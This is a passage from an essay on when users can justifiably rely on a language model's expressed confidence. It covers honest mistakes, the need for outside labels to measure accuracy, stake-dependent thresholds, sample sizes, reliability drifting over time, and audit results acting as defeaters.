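They acknowledge that current models are far from this goal and that training for it is hard. An example that teaches a model to say "I don't know" becomes wrong once the model learns the fact. A model might also learn a superficial rule, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, without tracking its own uncertainty.

Even a perfectly faithful model can make what Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes", where it is confident and wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 700 it would give the same right answer every time, and on 100 the same wrong answer every time. On the other 200 its answers vary, and half of those it gives are right. It faithfully expresses confidence in the first 800 answers and doubt about the other 200. A user who checks only the doubtful answers catches 100 mistakes but misses the 100 that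 the model gave with full confidence.

If 400 of the 800 confident answers had been wrong, the model would have expressed its uncertainty just as faithfully. Yona and colleagues write that users can act on faithful uncertainty whether or not the model turns out to be right. That is true when users choose which answers to check first, but not when they decide to skip a check, because that decision depends on how often the model's confident answers are right, which users can't measure without outside labels.

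### When reliance is justified

Someone who accepts an answer because of the model's confidence in it assumes that similar answers given with the same confidence are right often enough for their purpose. Each part of that assumption needs support.

We can know how often the model's answers are right only if someone has compared a sample of them with outside labels. Neither agreement among repeated answers nor the model's own approval can replace this comparison. Users don't have to make the comparison themselves, just as a nurse doesn't have to certify the reference thermometer, but they need some reason to trust whoever made it.

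The model's test record applies to a new question only if that question resembles the ones in the test, which is the usual assumption when applying results from a calibration set to later questions. The user must also consider anything else they know about the question. If it belongs to a recognisable group where the model does worse, the user should rely on the model's record for that group.

How often a model must be right before a user can rely on it depends on the stakes. Pettigrew, following Kenny Easwaran, sets the threshold for belief the way one would decide when to answer on a test that penalises wrong answers. If a mistake is nine times as bad as a right answer is good, people should believe only claims with a probability above 0.9. A model's confidence lets the user skip checks only if it separates right answers from wrong ones well enough to identify some answers whose probability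 of being right is above the threshold.

Higher stakes also require more labelled answers. A model with 90% accuracy has less than a 5% chance of getting 29 answers in a row right, so such a run is good evidence that its accuracy is above 90%. Equally good evidence that accuracy is above 99.9% would require a run of about 3,000 right answers. Few groups of similar questions have that many labelled answers, so when a mistake would be very serious, the user will usually have to check the answer itself.

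Finally, the claim has to be true now. Frise (2018), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, raises the problem that the reliability of a process can change over time. Weather forecasts, for instance, are more reliable than they used to be. A model's confidence can become less reliable after an update or a change in users' questions, so auditors have to keep checking recent answers.

A bad audit result should change what users do, even if it could be due to chance. Philosophers call such evidence a defeater. For example, Alice sees a vase that looks red, but a friend tells her that it is a white vase under a red light. She is no longer justified in believing that the vase is red, even if her friend is mistaken. Likewise, if an audit finds that only 70% of recent answers with a confidence of 0.9 were right, users should stop treating 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right until a larger sample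 shows that the result was a fluke or the developer has refitted the confidence.
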